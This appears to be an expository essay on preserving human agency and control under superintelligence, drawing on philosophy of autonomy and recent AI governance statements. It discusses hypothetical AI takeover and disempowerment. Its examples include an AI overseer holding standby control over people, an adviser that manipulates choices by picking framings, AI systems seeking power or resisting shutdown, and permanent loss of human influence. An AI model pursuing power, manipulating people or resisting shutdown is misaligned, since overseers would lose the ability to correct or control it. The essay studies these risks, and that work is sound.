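# Defining and preserving human agency and values under advanced artificial intelligence

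## The aim of keeping humanity in control, and the questions it raises

Keeping humanity in control of its future is a common aim among people who build, study or govern artificial intelligence (AI). They expect machines to become more capable than people, perhaps soon, and want people to keep deciding where society is heading after that. Many also want what people care about to survive the change. The worry behind this aim is much older than today's AI systems. Alan Turing, a pioneer of computing, and Norbert Wiener, a pioneer of automatic control, both voiced it within fifteen years of the Second World War. In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies adopted the aim in very similar words but argued over what it commits them to.

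### Basic terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A chess program on a phone beats every grandmaster, but it cannot plan a wedding or read an X-ray. A superintelligence would outdo the best planners and radiologists just as easily. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), an essay from Microsoft's AI division, distinguishes superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can match human performance at all tasks. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including scientific, economic and military ones. The economic and military capacities matter for the question of control, because an AI that surpassed people only at proving theorems would not by itself threaten anyone's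 control of a government.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers, its users or humanity want it to pursue, and these groups can want different things. For example, an AI shopping assistant that steers customers towards whatever earns the shop most is well aligned with the shop but badly with its customers.

Agency is the capacity to form one's own aims and to act so that those aims affect what happens. A woman who decides to open a bakery, finds premises and sells bread there is exercising agency. If the city refused her every permit, whatever she did, she would still have the aim but could not achieve it.

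Autonomy is the part of agency that concerns whether a person's aims are their own, not just whether they can achieve them. Suppose the same woman opened the bakery only because her father had drilled the idea into her since childhood. She can clearly run a bakery, but it is doubtful whether the aim was her own.

Control is the power to settle an outcome by deciding which way it goes. If a worker turns up an office thermostat that isn't connected to the boiler, and the sun then warms the room, she gets the outcome she wanted without controlling it. Influence is weaker than control. One voter among millions has some influence on an election but does not settle it.

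Alignment and control are related but different. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized by ASIS International, describes loss of control as a hypothetical situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control, and treats misalignment as something that makes it more likely. But even a well-aligned system could give people what they want without their controlling it, just as a passenger who falls asleep in a taxi may still arrive where he wanted to go.

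People can also lose autonomy when AI systems work as intended. In the safety report's categories, as outlined by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, loss of control comes under malfunctions, while risks to human autonomy come under "systemic risks", alongside effects on the labour market. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, gives an everyday example of a systemic risk: deciding which news stories to read on a screen without knowing why those stories appeared there. Nothing has malfunctioned in this case, and the reader can choose freely among the stories but has no say in which ones are offered.

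### History of the aim

Turing (1951) assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible, and concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage. The remark comes from *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. Turing noted that Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon* had already raised the idea, but made the remark almost in passing and did not explain what control would mean.

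Wiener (1960) made the fuller argument nine years later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He was answering the view that a machine can do only what its makers put into it, and so must always stay open to their correction. His counterexample was checkers programs that learned from past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, beat the people who had programmed them.

Wiener then gave two warnings, one of them about speed. A fast machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and human criticism, though possible in theory, then comes too late to be useful. Wiener compared this with ataxia, a disorder in which a patient has healthy muscles but gets no signal from them about the body's position, and so cannot stand. People with a working off switch could fail in the same way if they don't learn in time that they should press it.

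Wiener also warned that if people cannot interfere once the machine has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really have and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". A bottle factory run for maximum output may bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. If the scoring in war games does not match what the country wants, a machine that learns strategy from them may win on points even though the country does not survive.

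Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the worry its best-known image in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors of the gorilla accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and in a passage quoted in a Cato Institute review, Russell observes that gorillas now have "essentially no future" beyond what humans "deign to allow". The "gorilla problem" is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. The comparison applies even without cruelty, since gorillas in a well-guarded reserve can live much as their ancestors did while a government ministry decides whether the reserve will still exist in thirty years. The comparison is imperfect because people design AI, whereas gorillas had no part in designing humans. Russell's remedy relies on that difference. He proposes building machines whose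 only objective is to satisfy human preferences and which start out unsure what those preferences are, so that they have a reason to defer to people and let people switch them off.

By 2025, people were campaigning to keep humanity in control. *Keep The Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) called for closing the gates to AGI and superintelligence "before we lose control of our future". That October, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released a public statement. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as a call to stop superintelligence research.

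In 2026 company leaders adopted the language of human control but not the demand to stop. The Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future* took its headline from a post by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* listed individual agency, freedom and humanity's control over its own future as things to preserve. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, wrote that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. The article appeared during a dispute over which companies were sincere about keeping humans in control.

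### Four blanks

The idea that humanity should keep control of its future can win wide agreement partly because it leaves open who has control, what they control, how firmly, and for how long.

Humanity cannot act as a single body, so some narrower group has to exercise control, whether that is all adults by majority vote, national governments, or the staff of a few firms. Daly cites a Stanford University finding that industry produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025, and wants teachers and the neighbours of proposed data centres to have a say as well. Altman, according to the Free Press Journal, has warned against leaving the power of advanced AI with a small number of companies or countries, which implies that having humans in control is not enough.

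Hardly anyone wants humans to control every decision. According to Castro, Amodei complained that press coverage of Anthropic blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing one task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. That distinction is clear in extreme cases, but less clear for a system that drafts a country's tax code from beginning to end.

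Control can be more or less firm, and a formal power can be very weak. A minister may have the right to overrule the civil service but still sign whatever papers it sends, because there is no time to read them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within five, ten or twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. People could then keep all their legal powers and have no idea how to use them. An off switch that works on a machine indifferent to being switched off may also fail on one that resists because shutdown would defeat its objective.

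When people call for keeping humanity in control, the detail they most often omit is how long that control should last. Altman's answer is "always". A town that leases its waterworks to a company for twenty-five years gives up some control but will get it back, an option it would lose by selling. If a whole generation voted, freely and with full information, to give its authority to machines permanently, it would be exercising its own control but ending that of its grandchildren.

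In a speech, "humanity keeping control of its future" could refer to very different arrangements. It could mean that a majority of the world's adults can have any AI system shut down within a week, for as long as there are people. It could also mean only that some human official must sign each national budget until 2040. Nothing like the first arrangement has ever existed, and the second would still be met if an AI wrote every line of the budget.

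### Agency and values

The aim usually covers two things: people's power to shape what happens and the survival of what they care about. The difference matters to a farmer who is writing a will and wants the family land to stay a farm. If the children inherit the land outright, they have full power over it and may build a golf course. If it goes into a trust that permits only farming, the farm survives but the children have no say.

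The same split is possible for a whole society. People could stay in charge and, through many free decisions, come to honour things that would appal anyone alive today. Or machines could run the world faithfully by the values people hold in 2026, with nobody able to amend those values. Wiener's two warnings reflect this split, since the one about speed concerns people's power to intervene and the one about purposes concerns the machine's goals.

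Until now, human agency and human values have mostly been preserved together, because only people could carry out people's wishes. Even the farmer's trust needs living trustees and a court to enforce its terms. A sufficiently capable machine could enforce a set of values without people, so people need to ask which of the two they want to preserve, and which should give way when protecting one endangers the other.

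### Three test cases

Three imagined cases are the test for every definition in the sections that follow.

In the overseer case, a benevolent AI has the power to run the world but leaves people alone. It would step in only if they were about to make a grave mistake, such as starting a war that would kill billions, and it has never needed to.

In the adviser case, people make every decision, and no machine has authority over anyone. But people always follow the recommendations of an AI adviser, which can predict how they will respond to each thing it might tell them.

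In the ruling few case, AI perfectly obeys a handful of humans, who use it to control everyone else. The rest of humanity has no means of removing them.

Wiener's article describes an earlier version of the adviser case. People want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, Wiener wrote, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. The clever Greek slave of a duller Roman must often have "dominated the actions of his master rather than obeyed his wishes". All three cases are hard because two people can agree on every fact in them and still disagree about whether anyone has lost control. In the overseer case, for instance, daily life may be the same as it would have been without an overseer. Someone who judges control by what actually happens will conclude that humanity has lost none, while someone who judges it by who could overrule whom will conclude that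 humanity is subordinate to the overseer.

### Two criticisms

The aim has critics of two sorts, some of whom also hold it. One criticism is that it is too vague to guide anyone. Amodei has accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" when they invoke human control and agency without changing what they build. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies have no better plan than to let AI take charge, and that they hide this behind pleasing words about democracy. OpenAI's statement proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would follow a breach. The Cato Institute review of Russell's book had already blamed the lack of usable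 advice for governments on "safe and controllable" having no precise meaning. A mild form of this criticism is that people could define the aim precisely but have been too lazy to do so. A harsher form is that no precise definition would capture what people want when they ask to stay in control.

The other criticism is that the aim cannot be achieved. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who did not want humanity to lose power permanently but saw no alternative. The argument's first premise is that superintelligence is coming and nobody can now stop it, and its second is that people cannot stay in charge once it exists. Mowshowitz comes close to accepting the second premise but rejects the resignation in the first, since the only tolerable plan he knows of is not to build superintelligence. OpenAI also partly accepts the second premise.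 In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), it acknowledges that even a perfectly aligned AI, if it were vastly beyond our understanding, "may also be beyond our control".

The strength of this second criticism depends on the answer to the first. If control only means that officials keep signing budgets, nobody can show that it is impossible, because a superintelligence could let them continue. Giving a worldwide majority the power to shut down any AI within a week is a far more demanding goal, and people would have trouble reaching it even if AI made no further progress.

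## What agency is for a single person

Philosophers disagree about what agency is, even for one person with no AI involved. Defining it as the capacity to form aims and act on them with effect leaves open what makes an aim one's own, how much a person must be able to do to achieve it, and whether it matters that someone else could have stopped her. Each of the main accounts fits some cases well and at least one badly, and they lead to opposite conclusions about the overseer and the adviser.

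### Plans that bind later conduct

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, the philosopher Michael Bratman describes people as organizing their lives over time by making partial plans and letting them shape later decisions. For example, his plan to visit his sister in Boston next month gives him a reason to look for an airline ticket and rules out a ticket to Paris for the same days. It leaves open how he will get from the airport to her house, because he can trust himself to settle that later. On Bratman's account, rationality requires people to work out the means in time, to keep their plans compatible, and not to reopen a plan without new information. Some creatures pursue goals without planning, so his account describes human agency but not every kind of agency.

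The rule against reopening plans is hard to justify. Hinchman (2014) asks how an intention could have rational stability. Suppose that on the morning of the flight Bratman no longer feels like going, though he has learned nothing new. If the reasons for the visit are still good, he can act on them without the plan, and if they aren't, keeping to the plan looks stubborn. Bratman's answer, given to Stanford News (2018), is that a kind of coherence among plans is "essential to our self-governance". Someone who decided everything afresh each morning could hardly raise a child or build a house.

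The account is weaker on where plans come from. The baker whose father drilled the idea into her may sign the lease, buy the flour and hire staff in exactly the right order, and she has no faults as a planner.

### Desires a person endorses

Harry Frankfurt tried to explain what makes a motive a person's own in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; summarised in course notes from Pomona College). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A person's will is the first-order desire that moves him to act. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug so that he can understand them better, but doesn't want to take the drug. His desire to feel the craving is not a second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to move him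 to act.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts. The unwilling addict wishes that his craving did not move him, and takes the drug against his will. The wanton addict has no view on which of his desires should move him to act. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. He would take the drug even if he weren't, so his will is not free. Frankfurt still holds that he takes it "freely and of his own free will", because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to move him.

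A manipulator, however, could tamper with both the craving and the endorsement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the regress that follows if an endorsement counts only when it is itself authentic. A third-order desire must then endorse the second-order one, a fourth-order desire must endorse the third, and so on. The meaning of "endorsing" a desire is also ambiguous. If it means admitting that the desire is part of oneself, an addict can endorse any compulsion. If it means approving of the desire, people lack autonomy whenever they act on a trait they dislike in themselves, such as impatience.

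Gerald Dworkin (1981) answered the worry about manipulation by adding a second condition for autonomy. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, he holds that a person is autonomous when she identifies with the influences that motivate her and came to do so in an acceptable way. *Personal Autonomy* (Vice, 1999) quotes Dworkin's wording of the second condition, which excludes influences that make the process "in some way alien to the individual". It argues that some people meet both conditions and still lack autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Dworkin later required only the capacity to ask whether one identifies with one's desires.

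A hard case for Dworkin is a woman who, after careful thought, joins a strict religious order and vows to obey her superior in everything. Nobody manipulated her, so she counts as autonomous on his account, though someone else now decides where she lives and what she reads. Some philosophers would therefore also require that a person not live under another's orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that this requirement limits autonomy to ways of life the theorist finds acceptable.

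### How the desires arose

John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) instead judges whether a desire is a person's own by how it developed. The desire is hers if she paid attention to its development and did not resist, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that hampers self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. A brainwashed soldier who wholeheartedly endorses his cause fails this test, though he can pass Frankfurt's.

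The baker is a harder case for Christman. Suppose she hated and resisted her father's lessons at nine, but at forty has thought hard about how she came to baking and is glad she did. Her desire to bake is still not her own under the 1991 test. Christman later asked instead whether a person would feel alienated from a desire if she reflected on its history, and the baker would not. But she judges that history by standards her father may also have taught her. Christman concedes in an encyclopedia entry on autonomy that it is unclear whether historical accounts escape the problems of the endorsement view.

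### Options and capabilities

A person can have desires that are entirely her own but no way to act on them. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), imagined a man trapped in a pit for the rest of his life. He has enough food, but his only choices are trivial ones, such as when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his left ear. Raz also imagined a woman on a desert island with a fierce animal that hunts her day and night. Her choices are momentous, but all of them are about staying alive. Raz concluded that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options, the mental abilities to form and carry out fairly complex intentions, and freedom from coercion and manipulation, which he called independence. His account fits less well with a dissident in a cell who refuses every day to sign a false confession. The dissident has few options and is under heavy coercion, but he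 does not seem to lack agency. Raz could reply that the dissident is using his capacity for autonomy without having an autonomous life.

Amartya Sen judged how well a society treats people by their capabilities, the range of what they can really do and be. In lectures published in 1985, he defined "agency freedom" as what a person is free to do and achieve in pursuit of whatever goals or values she thinks important, including goals that do not benefit her. A woman who fasts in protest is using this freedom, while one who starves because she has no food is not. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen distinguished a person's control from her effective freedom. She can have effective freedom without control if other people act as she would choose, and do so because she would choose it.

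Sen tested that idea in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) with the example of a disabled person who cannot leave home without help. She can go out whenever she likes if kind volunteers always come, or if she has well-paid servants who must obey her. Her capability is the same in both cases, but the volunteers, unlike the servants, could stop coming. Sen thought this difference mattered too, although measuring capabilities does not detect it.

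### Freedom from domination

Philip Pettit, who has done most to revive the Roman idea of liberty, builds a theory on that difference. According to *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026), a person is dominated in a choice when another agent can interfere in it at will, or more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it with a worse one (by attaching a penalty, for example), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. If an employer could fire staff for their political opinions but lets them speak freely at election time, the staff are still dominated, because they speak only with the employer's permission.

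Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, illustrates the idea with a person who finds every door open, but a doorkeeper could shut any of them whenever he liked. The doorkeeper has what Pettit calls standby control over the person, as a kindly master has over a slave. Pettit adds that people can be dominated without knowing it, though the dominating agent must be aware of having the power. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that present-day AI already subjects its users to arbitrary and unaccountable power in this sense.

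Having power over someone is not domination if that power is under control. In one of Pettit's examples, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them without twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. If she asks for them tonight, Bob can refuse, but only on the terms she set. Philosophers disagree about what such control requires. Some think it is enough that reliable rules known to everyone concerned govern the power, while others think the people concerned must control it themselves.

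The usual counterexample to Pettit is the family, since parents have a great deal of unchecked power over small children and few people want to abolish it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that laws on children's rights improved family life by reducing that power, and that whatever power must remain is a drawback worth accepting. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, objects more fundamentally that if citizens are strong enough to resist their government, then together they are also strong enough to dominate any one of their number. If Simpson is right, nobody has ever been free in Pettit's sense, so AI could not take that freedom away.

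### Black, Jones and the overseer

Two years before writing about addicts, Frankfurt told a story that closely matches the overseer case. *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) argues against the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. It first considers threats. Suppose Jones decides to do something for his own reasons. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and he does it, still for his original reasons. The threat would have been enough to make him act, but he didn't act because of it, so he seems just as responsible as before. A critic could object that Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty.

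Frankfurt therefore changed the example. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to reveal his intentions. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and is an excellent judge of what he will decide. Perhaps Jones's face always twitches before he chooses one option and never before he chooses the other. If Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will make him decide for it, with a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain. Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black's presence did not change what happened. But Frankfurt also accepts, of Jones, that "What action he performs is not up to him."

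Frankfurt says in a footnote that a machine programmed to do what Black does could take his place. The overseer case extends this idea to a whole civilization. Suppose the world's governments come close to a war that would kill billions but, after much argument, decide against it. An AI overseer is ready to stop them but does not need to. People reach the decision for their own reasons, and history would have gone the same way if nobody had built the overseer.

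Frankfurt's conclusion was about responsibility. It extends to agency only if agency also depends on what actually led people to act. His later account of the will supports that assumption, because the only question there is whether the desire that moved someone was the one he wanted to move him. On that account, the people who rejected the war kept their agency in full. On Pettit's account, they had already lost it, however wisely they chose, because the overseer had standby control over them. They had also lost control of whether there would be a war, just as Jones had no control over which action he performed.

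Both verdicts are open to doubt. Uzquiano's *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common reply to Frankfurt, the "flicker of freedom" response, which holds that Jones keeps a small alternative because he could have shown the sign that would have brought Black in. Similarly, humanity could at least start to choose the war and force the overseer to act. This alternative is real, but it would not give anyone much power over what happens next.

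Secrecy is more important, because Frankfurt's argument works only if Black's readiness plays no part in what Jones does. If people knew about the overseer, that knowledge could change why they act, even if the overseer never interfered. Governments might let arms treaties lapse because a great war had become impossible, or might ask what the overseer would tolerate before asking what they wanted. They would then be more like another of Frankfurt's characters, who is so frightened by a threat that he forgets his earlier decision and acts from fear alone.

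Pettit's verdict can also be challenged on the grounds that Black wants one particular action, while the overseer would prevent only a few catastrophes. An adequate range of options in Raz's sense hardly needs to include killing billions of people. Pettit would answer that an AI able to run the world could also close the bakery, whether or not it ever would. But by Pettit's own formula, domination is a matter of degree and depends partly on how congenial the powerful agent finds intrusion, so an AI with a deep aversion to meddling would dominate people less than a capricious one. Republicans usually say that the remedy for a master is to reduce his power, not to improve his character, but they had in mind human masters, whose character nobody had designed. The overseer starts to look like Bob with the keys if people can inspect the AI's aversion to meddling and restore it when it weakens,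 but it is still a kindly master if they cannot.

It also matters whether someone holds the power. Frankfurt says that natural forces could replace Black without changing the result. For Pettit they would change it completely, because a landslide can take away a person's options but cannot dominate her. If the overseer were a mechanism with no will and no awareness of its power, it would be unclear whom people were subject to. Sparks and Jayaram find that theories of freedom based on relations between people cannot easily explain what is troubling about a society ruled by automation.

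### The adviser

The adviser takes away no options, so its effect on agency depends on what its advice does to the people who follow it. On Sen's account, their agency may well grow. If a farmer saves his orchard by following advice about irrigation, he has achieved something he values, and it makes little difference who thought of the method.

On Frankfurt's account, the answer depends on whether people want to follow the adviser. Those who always take its advice and are glad to do so act freely. But if they would keep taking it even after coming to wish they didn't, their will is not free, and they resemble Frankfurt's willing addict. Someone who already wishes she relied on the adviser less, but still obeys it every time, resembles his unwilling addict.

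For Bratman, a person's existing plans should narrow down her later choices, but here the adviser's recommendations narrow them instead. If it recommends cancelling her trip to Boston, she cancels, though she may still have one firm plan, which is to do whatever the adviser recommends. One could defend her by saying that advice from a reliable source is new information, which always justifies reconsidering a plan. This defence is convincing when the adviser reports a storm over Boston, but less convincing when it gives no reason.

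For Dworkin, Christman and Raz, it matters whether the adviser manipulates people. Suppose there are five truthful ways to describe a job offer, and the adviser can predict that a young man will accept after hearing either of two of them and refuse after hearing any of the others. By choosing a description, the adviser decides whether he takes the job. To apply Christman's test, we could ask how he would react if he saw all five descriptions with the predictions beside them. The wish to take the job is his own if he would not mind, but not if he would be outraged. A sufficiently good adviser could predict that reaction too, and use only descriptions he would not mind it choosing. An adviser that tried and failed to manipulate someone would still wrong her. Christman's 1988 survey, *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, distinguishes autonomy as a psychological condition, which she would keep,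 from autonomy as a right against such attempts, which the adviser would have violated.

Pettit counts misrepresenting an option as interference, so on his account an adviser that could deceive people at will would dominate everyone who trusts it, even if it never misled anyone. A family doctor could deceive her patients too, but they can get a second opinion, and a medical board can revoke her license. People who always follow one adviser have no such check, even if they are legally free to ignore its advice.

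### Vallor's objection to the word "superhuman"

Shannon Vallor (2024), a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that talk of "superhuman" AI already devalues human agency, whatever the machines go on to do. She points out that people call these systems superhuman because they solve problems faster or more accurately than humans. But these systems have no consciousness, empathy or moral intelligence, she argues, so the label makes sense only if a human is just a slower problem-solver. In her view, "The most ordinary human does vastly more than the most powerful AI system." Vallor agrees that dangerous AI urgently needs better governance, but denies that anyone has to call it superhuman to make that case.

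One can reply that "superhuman", like "superintelligence", need only describe performance at tasks. A crane can lift more than any human, but that doesn't make people inferior versions of cranes. Whether AI could take control away from people depends mainly on what it can do, and Jones would have no more options if Black were a machine with no inner life. This reply is less complete on Pettit's account, which requires a dominating agent to be aware of its power. If Vallor is right that an AI tool is "dark inside", and if awareness requires consciousness, then the AI itself could not dominate anyone, though its owners could.

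Vallor's warning applies to anyone who judges agency by output. Suppose a city replaces its planning board with an AI system and counts only the permits issued each week. By that measure, the city would clearly improve, even if residents no longer had any say in what gets built.

### Several aims with one name

The accounts all distinguish agency from being safe and well supplied, since the man in the pit is both. They also agree that people can have agency without doing everything themselves, so someone who hires an accountant has not given hers up. But the accounts differ on the test cases, and each implies that people should protect something different.

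| Account | What people would have to keep | Overseer | Adviser | Ruling few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The ability to make and keep long-range plans | Survives | Weakened if the advice replaces their own plans | Survives only as far as the rulers are predictable |
| Endorsement | Motives they want to act on | Survives | Survives for willing followers, unless the adviser engineered their willingness | Survives for willing subjects |
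| History | Desires whose origins they would accept | Survives | Depends on how the adviser persuades | Depends on whether the rulers shape desires |
| Options and independence | Varied options, without coercion or manipulation | Survives | Lost if the adviser manipulates | Lost |
| Non-domination | Freedom from anyone's unchecked power to interfere | Lost | Lost if the adviser could mislead at will | Lost |
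| Capabilities | Real power to achieve what they value | Survives, with less control | May grow | Shrinks to what the rulers allow |

Agency is lost in the overseer case only on the non-domination account, though the other verdicts in that column assume that the overseer's presence does not change how people think and act. None of the accounts implies that agency survives unconditionally under the ruling few, but a subject who has come to love the rulers keeps hers on Frankfurt's account. Anyone who wants to quantify agency must first decide which account's version of it to measure.

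The choice of definition would also affect what people do about an actual overseer. Someone who wants to preserve agency in Pettit's sense has a reason to dismantle the overseer or bring it under human control, even if it is perfectly benevolent. Someone who cares about capabilities has a reason to keep it if it prevents wars, because people killed in a war can no longer achieve anything they value. Both could sign the same statement in favour of preserving human agency and then vote on opposite sides in a parliament on whether to switch the overseer off.

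## Whether humanity as a whole controls its future, and how it could lose that control

A parliament that votes on whether to switch off an overseer can act as one body because it has rules for counting votes and officials who carry out the result, but humanity as a whole has neither. The accounts of personal agency all start from someone who forms aims and acts on them, and eight billion people may not together form a single agent of that kind. If they don't, the claim that humanity controls its future is either already false or means something looser than it seems to.

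### Groups as agents

Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) argues that some groups really are agents. A group qualifies if it has a view of how things are, goals for how they should be, and a way of acting on both. A company or a court can meet these conditions, but people waiting at a bus stop don't, even if they all want the same bus.

The difficulty is keeping the group's views consistent. Suppose three councillors have to decide whether an AI system should take over the city's tax assessments. They all agree that it should if and only if it makes fewer mistakes than the staff and the staff could take the work back later. They vote as follows.

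| | The system makes fewer mistakes | Staff could take the work back | Hand the work over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor's answers are consistent. But the council, by two votes to one each time, accepts that both conditions hold and rejects the action that everyone agreed should follow from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that a voting rule will sometimes leave the group with contradictory or incomplete views if it can handle any combination of consistent individual opinions, gives every voter the same weight, and settles each proposition in the same way, from the votes on that proposition alone.

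The council could vote only on the two conditions and let the decision follow from them, but then it would hand over the tax work against the wishes of two of its three members. If it voted only on the decision, it would keep the staff but could give no reason that a majority accepts. List and Pettit conclude that a group that reasons consistently must sometimes hold a view most of its members reject.

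Humanity has no procedure for forming such a view, though it has occasionally acted as if it had one. Every member state of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and a worldwide vaccination campaign ended smallpox. But each of these was an agreement between states for a single purpose. A body that could settle every large question in this way would be a world government, and anyone who shares Pettit's worries about domination would want to know who could check its power.

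### The view that nobody steers now

Sceptics go further and deny that anybody directs history at present. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the combined waste wipes out everyone's profit. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farmer runs one, they all make $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste, so he makes $999 while the others make $699. The others copy him, and profits fall back to zero. Every farmer can see what is happening and none wants it, but no farmer can prevent it alone. Alexander finds the same pattern in arms races and in much of politics, and personifies it as Moloch, a god whose worshippers sacrificed their children.

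The economist Robin Hanson has long taken a similar view of history's largest changes, arguing that humanity never collectively decided to replace foraging with farming, or farming with industry. People adopted what worked or lost ground to neighbours who did, and their descendants came to hold values that would have shocked their ancestors.

If this is right, AI cannot take control of the future away from humanity, because humanity has never had it. Some people who worry about AI accept much of the sceptics' picture. One online commenter who defends *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper on how people could lose power without it being seized, doubts that even prime ministers and chief executives really direct their institutions. In the commenter's view, such a leader "serves the local god" in exchange for status and money.

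However, people can influence an outcome that nobody controls. Nobody decides how English changes, and academies that try to direct a language mostly fail. Still, English has been shaped by what its speakers find useful, funny or embarrassing, and different speakers would have made it a different language. Even the fate of Alexander's lake depends on what the farmers are like. If most of them would be ashamed to pollute it, it might stay clean. A thousand machines that pursued only profit would have no shame to restrain them. So the sceptics may be right that humanity has little control, but people could still have a great deal of influence to lose.

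### Decision, influence and dependence

Even when people neither control nor influence an institution, it can serve them because it cannot run without them. A city's tram system shows all three relations. Residents control an outcome when they vote in a referendum on a new line and the city follows the result. They influence an outcome when so few of them ride the number 9 that the company drops the route, though no rider decided that it should. The company pays its drivers decently partly because it needs them to run the trams.

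A group without power can still be well cared for if others depend on it, but only while that dependence lasts. In 1915 American farmers fed, sheltered and doctored more than 20 million horses and mules, which had no say in how they were treated. By 1960, after tractors had spread, about 3 million were left. People are in a stronger position than horses because they can also vote, buy, strike and riot. But some of those powers may work only while people are needed. For example, workers gain nothing by striking against an employer who doesn't need them.

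### Three kinds of disempowerment

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) instead classifies the loss of power by what people lose. Domination, in his usage, means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A good basketball coach has power over the players but does not dominate them, because they consent to that power and it serves their interests. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful work. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

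These distinctions undermine a quick argument for expecting disempowerment, which is that AI systems will gain power and people will therefore lose it. This follows only if one party's gain in power is always another's loss. That is true of power over others, since nobody can dominate without someone being dominated, but not of the power to get things done. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and therefore more power to get things done, while patients gain years of life in which to do things. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that it helps with almost any goal, which is a reason to seek the power to get things done. Showing that people would lose by this requires a further argument.

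Bales considers two possibilities. The first is that AI systems might seek power over people in order to use their labour or stop them from interfering. This is most plausible if the systems are strong enough to overpower people, but not so strong that human labour is worthless to them and human resistance harmless. It is also more plausible if they gain more by force than by trade. Otherwise an AI might simply hire people, which need not ruin anyone's life. The second possibility is that AI systems might take so many resources that too little remains for people. This is likely only if some of them have goals so vast that more resources would always help achieve them.

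Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require extremely powerful AI, and that the existing arguments for expecting such AI are speculative. AI has advanced a long way since he wrote in 2024, but higher scores on mathematics tests don't resolve the part of his doubt that concerns what goals AI systems will have.

Under Bales's definitions, humanity is not disenfranchised in the ruling few case, even though the rulers dominate everyone else and could incapacitate them at any time. This is because he counts even "the dictatorial whims of a single human" as human influence over civilization. He mentions people using AI to seize power as a separate route to disempowerment, but sets it aside. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use "humanity keeps control" as a goal. A world with one dictator and eight billion subjects meets that goal if control by some humans is enough,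 while humanity has never met it if all adults must have a share.

The other two cases are also hard to classify. The overseer has unused power over people, which Bales treats as domination only in a potential sense. People still shape civilization, but they could not carry out a catastrophic decision. As for the adviser, Bales remarks in a footnote that AI could direct civilization by shaping what people believe and want. He does not call this disenfranchisement but thinks it raises similar issues.

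Most people who fear disempowerment fear that it would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) defines disempowerment as permanent when people have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. People can still hold formal authority after this happens. For example, a parliament might still have the legal right to dismiss its AI administrators after everyone who could do their work had retired.

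### The gradual disempowerment argument

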